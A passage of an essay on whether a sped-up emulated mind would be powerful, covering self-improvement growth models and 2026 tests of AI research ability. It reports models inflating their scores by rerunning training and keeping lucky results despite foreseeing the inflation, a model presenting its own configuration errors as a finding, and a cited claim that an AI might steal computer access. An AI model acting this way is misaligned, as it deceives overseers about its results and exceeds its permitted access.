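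Those messages also limit the speed directly. A message takes about a microsecond to get from one part of LineShine to another. If a signal between two distant brain regions takes 10 milliseconds, an emulation running at about 9,300 times normal speed has that one microsecond to deliver it. At a million times normal speed it has 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres, so the machine would have to be very compact as well as very powerful. Special hardware could do far better than a general-purpose supercomputer, but the second premise requires a great deal of engineering.

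### Does everything else stay the same?

Of the five enhancements, speed changes the rest of the mind least. If a computer runs every step of an emulation twice as fast, each signal still arrives after the same number of steps, so nothing inside the emulated brain changes.

Speeding up a brain works only if everything speeds up together. Signals in a brain travel along paths of different lengths, so Feng and colleagues had to preserve a separate delay for each connection. Suppose an engineer made the neurons ten times faster but left a 10-millisecond signal delay unchanged. A neuron that used to fire once before the signal arrived would now fire ten times, and circuits that depend on timing would probably stop working. Adding neurons or connections causes a similar problem, because existing neurons have to learn to use their new inputs.

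An emulation also has to supply the hormones, sights and sounds that a brain normally gets from its body and the world. To a mind running a million times faster, a musical note of 1,000 vibrations a second would seem to vibrate about once every 17 minutes. Such a mind would need simulated surroundings that ran at its own speed.

The fast mind would also need company. If a colleague took five seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like 58 days. Psychiatrists have reported anxiety, confusion and hallucinations in prisoners kept alone for months, and the fast mind could spend thousands of years alone in one day. Vinge's prediction that it would burn out within weeks of outside time may be optimistic. An operator could run several people at the same speed so they could talk to each other. But the experiment would then be about a small society instead of one mind, and a society can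 keep a project going after its founders lose interest.

Boredom and lack of motivation are harder to fix. A forecaster could lose interest in next year's election over a million subjective years of work on it. The operator could restore the emulation from the same saved state after each subjective day of work, so that it started fresh a million times per outside day. But it would forget everything it hadn't written down and start each day with the same mistaken beliefs.

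None of this refutes the possibility argument. An emulation that stayed sane and interested for only ten subjective years would still finish ten years' work in a little over five minutes. But the argument then supports a claim about a person with a few extra years, who is easier to imagine and probably less powerful than a person with a few extra millennia.

### A thousand years of being a dog

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand subjective years of life. At a millionfold speed-up those years would pass in under nine hours, but it is hard to believe that the dog would have learned algebra by the end.

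Yudkowsky makes the same point with a human example. Some people probably can't understand linear algebra however hard they try. With unlimited paper, time and patience, such a person could still work out by hand every step of a program that simulated John von Neumann. They would write down correct proofs without understanding linear algebra any better than before. Any mind that can follow simple rules can carry out any computation in this sense, so we can infer very little from this ability about what the mind can understand.

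There may be subjects that humans can't understand, just as dogs can't understand algebra. Yudkowsky observes that all the future technologies we can imagine seem to require no more than human powers of abstraction. He doesn't treat this as strong evidence that greater powers would be useless, because we would have trouble imagining a technology we couldn't grasp.

Bostrom argues that any form of superintelligence could in time build the others. He distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do after first building other minds or tools. A sped-up person might never have a thought that requires a larger brain, but might design a larger brain that could have it.

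People can try to build a better mind, which dogs can't do because they don't do engineering. The AI industry is a large attempt to do this. We don't know whether human intelligence is enough to succeed, though a sped-up person would have much longer to try. Some of the work would require experiments that faster thinking wouldn't speed up. If the attempt succeeded, the improved forecasts would come from the new mind rather than the sped-up person.

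### Benthall's argument that self-improvement stalls

The idea of indirect reach depends on minds being able to build better minds, and Benthall argues that this process would run into trouble. He begins with a formula from Bostrom's book:

dI/dt = O ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power"), and R is its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). If the system works on itself, O rises with I:

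O = αI + β

where αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside engineers. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the intelligence explosion. Benthall points out that R might rise instead, because a system would find the easy improvements first. If R rises in a straight line with I, growth settles down to a fixed amount per year.

The table shows how strongly the growth of intelligence depends on R. In every row, intelligence starts at 1, initially grows by 0.1 a year, and gets no outside help.

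| How resistance changes | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 2.0 | 6.0 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

After ten years the four systems are still fairly close together, so early progress would be weak evidence about which row is right. None of the rows levels off completely. Even with resistance rising in proportion, the system ends at eleven times its starting level.

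But the meaning of "eleven times" is unclear, because neither Bostrom nor Benthall has a unit for intelligence. If we measured intelligence by the logarithm of I, the explosive growth in the first row would become steady growth of 0.1 a year. Whether growth is explosive or steady therefore depends on the choice of scale until someone ties the scale to something measurable, such as a forecasting score or the time needed to design a better chip.

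Benthall expects high resistance because he thinks prediction is an essential part of intelligence and is hard to improve from the inside. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule can improve in four ways.

| Factor | What limits it | Resistance to self-improvement, according to Benthall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
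| Prior beliefs | The true prior | Infinite, because the system cannot alter them |
| Data | Nothing | Unknown |

He concludes that a system trying to improve itself would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that both depend on the world outside it. If better hardware and data get harder to find, growth slows and there is no explosion. He suggests that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls computing hardware and stored data. He says that the argument is not decisive and that each of the four factors leaves room for doubt.

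Predictive accuracy has a limit, but a system well below that limit can still improve. To update exactly on 300 yes-or-no causes that might interact, a predictor would have to check about 10⁹⁰ combinations. No computer can check that many one by one, so every real predictor uses approximations, and it could be possible to keep finding better ones for a long time.

Hardware limits speed only if the hardware is fixed. A better algorithm gets more out of the same chip, and a program can spread to more machines. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer spreading to waiting for new chips, and notes that it might buy or steal access to other computers. Benthall could answer that this is no longer purely self-improvement, which is true by his definition but doesn't change the result.

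The claim that a system can't alter its prior beliefs is true only because of how Benthall defines them. In practice, a forecaster's starting beliefs about one question come largely from evidence about other questions. The person who thought that only one coin in a hundred was biased could have examined coins from similar bags first. Under Benthall's definition, that would count as using data, but the person would still have a better prior for the next bag.

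The argument then depends mostly on data, where he lists the resistance as unknown. A mind that chooses its own tests can need far less data than one that only watches. If a metal melts at one of 1,024 temperature settings, a researcher who picks each setting can find the right one in ten tests by halving the remaining range each time. Someone who sees results only at random settings would need roughly a thousand results to be as precise.

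Yudkowsky also offers a check on whether a field is short of data or short of thought. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the scarce resource. Particle accelerators and large telescopes run on tight schedules around the clock because the instruments are scarce. The check is rough, since some laboratory experiments run overnight by themselves, and laboratories buy equipment to suit researchers who think at human speed. If the researchers thought a thousand times faster, they would run short of equipment.

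Other parts of intelligence could also improve more than prediction does. A system could get much better at mathematics or programming, where it already has everything it needs to check an answer, while its forecasts of world events hardly improved. Those gains in mathematics or programming might be enough for it to design a better system.

### How much room is there above people?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala takes limits on prediction seriously but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He also concludes that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world abilities in a fairly short time. This second claim is modest, since an outcome can be unlikely even if we can't rule it out.

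Sotala's case depends partly on what a mind needs to predict. He starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then asks how well a mind can use a small amount of data to learn which of its own actions will work. Learning this can be much easier than predicting events. For example, a chess player who finds a move that is good against every reply doesn't need to predict the opponent's reply.

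How far people are from the limits of prediction varies by field. Forecasters of day-to-day weather have covered about two-thirds of the distance to the estimated limit, while nobody has a good estimate for politics. Benthall's bounds exist in both fields, but weather is the only one of the two where we have any idea how much a better mind could gain within them.

Sotala's account of human expertise also suggests that a capable mind would not have to predict very far ahead. Drawing on Klein's research, he describes experts as people who recognize a situation, know roughly what should happen next, and notice quickly when it doesn't. Novices try to reason through every option and often still do badly. For a mind with an expert's skill, adapting quickly would matter more than having a master plan.

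Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of going as predicted, and any failure ruins it. The plan succeeds 11% of the time. Halving the prediction errors raises the chance of success to 90% for each step and 35% for the whole plan. If the mind instead predicts no better but can repair three out of four failures as they happen, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the plan 60% of the time.

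Extra speed helps with repairs because a fast mind can think more between a failure and the point when it becomes permanent. The gain is small where failures can't be repaired, as with a rocket that has exploded, or where the mind learns of them too late. This gain is in what the mind achieves, so a forecasting score wouldn't measure it.

### Measuring the returns

These disagreements are mostly about quantities that nobody had measured when the arguments were first made. Yudkowsky proposed replacing intuitions about these quantities with explicit curves for the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves by using its gains in speed, size or method to improve itself.

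He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. It would grow if k was above 1 and die out if k was below 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the reactor's 56th and 57th layers. The reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

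For a mind that improves itself, k can stand for how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is constant and less than 1, then

total improvement = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

A k of 0.5 doubles the original gain, a k of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a k of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. So even a process that eventually fizzles out can first multiply the original gain many times. Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1 because each new step costs exponentially more. In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, much as in today's world economy. In the "explosion", k is far above 1.

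He suggests three steps for turning positions into predictions. First, each side writes down its growth curves and says which historical facts would count against them. Next, someone puts all the curves into a common model to show exactly where the sides disagree. Finally, researchers give each combination of curves a starting probability and update it on the historical record. He expects the first step to help mainly by exposing hidden assumptions.

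Yudkowsky believes in an intelligence explosion but no longer expects hardware speed to be one of its main causes. He guesses that better algorithms will contribute more. The thought experiment that speeds up a mind without changing its algorithm therefore leaves out what he considers the most important cause.

Researchers can now measure small parts of this question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Fable's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods.

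Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the results that were best by luck. In their reasoning, they had predicted that this would inflate their scores. Extra computing power helped little because the models used part of it to inflate their scores this way.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, so carrying out ideas is difficult, as well as having them. The result comes from a single task and can't be converted into a value of k. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier. A series of such tests would start to produce the measured curve that Yudkowsky asked for.

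### Are today's AI systems evidence about a sped-up person?

AI models already write much faster than people, and the maker can sometimes change the speed without changing the model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers can run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price. A customer can get one answer sooner, or two answers in less time than one used to take, but the second answer helps only if someone can tell which of the two is better.

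Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that models can be bad at judging what they produce. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A human author would have had to revise all of that work.

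The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a cluttered chart, while a designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who looked at a few of the empty answers would probably have noticed the mistake in minutes, so the model missed it because it did not question the result, not because it lacked time.

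*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. Even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index fell short.

A mind that mistook its own errors for discoveries would gain little from a million extra attempts, since it could easily choose the wrong one. But a sped-up Epoch employee would, by assumption, still have the employee's judgement, and so would know when a first draft needed more work. The models' failures are therefore only weak evidence that a sped-up person would gain little from the extra time.

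The successes of language models are also weak evidence about the fast person, because a model differs from a person in much more than speed. It was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may explain much of what it does well. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it simulates human writing rather than emulating a human writer, so it can fail in new situations for reasons that would not affect a person.

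Findings about the models also go out of date quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A person's abilities don't change that fast, so results from the models are better evidence of where AI is going than of what a fixed mind could do with more time.

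People would be better subjects for part of the experiment. Epoch AI, or a similar organisation, could give an employee one day for a task and ten days for another of equal difficulty, with all the documents supplied at the start and no news after that. Graders who did not know how long the employee had for each task could then compare the results. This would measure the value of a tenfold speed-up without changing the person's brain, knowledge or judgement. Experiments on living people could not test speed-ups much beyond 10,000-fold, because even a forty-year career spent on a one-day question would provide only about 10,000 working days.
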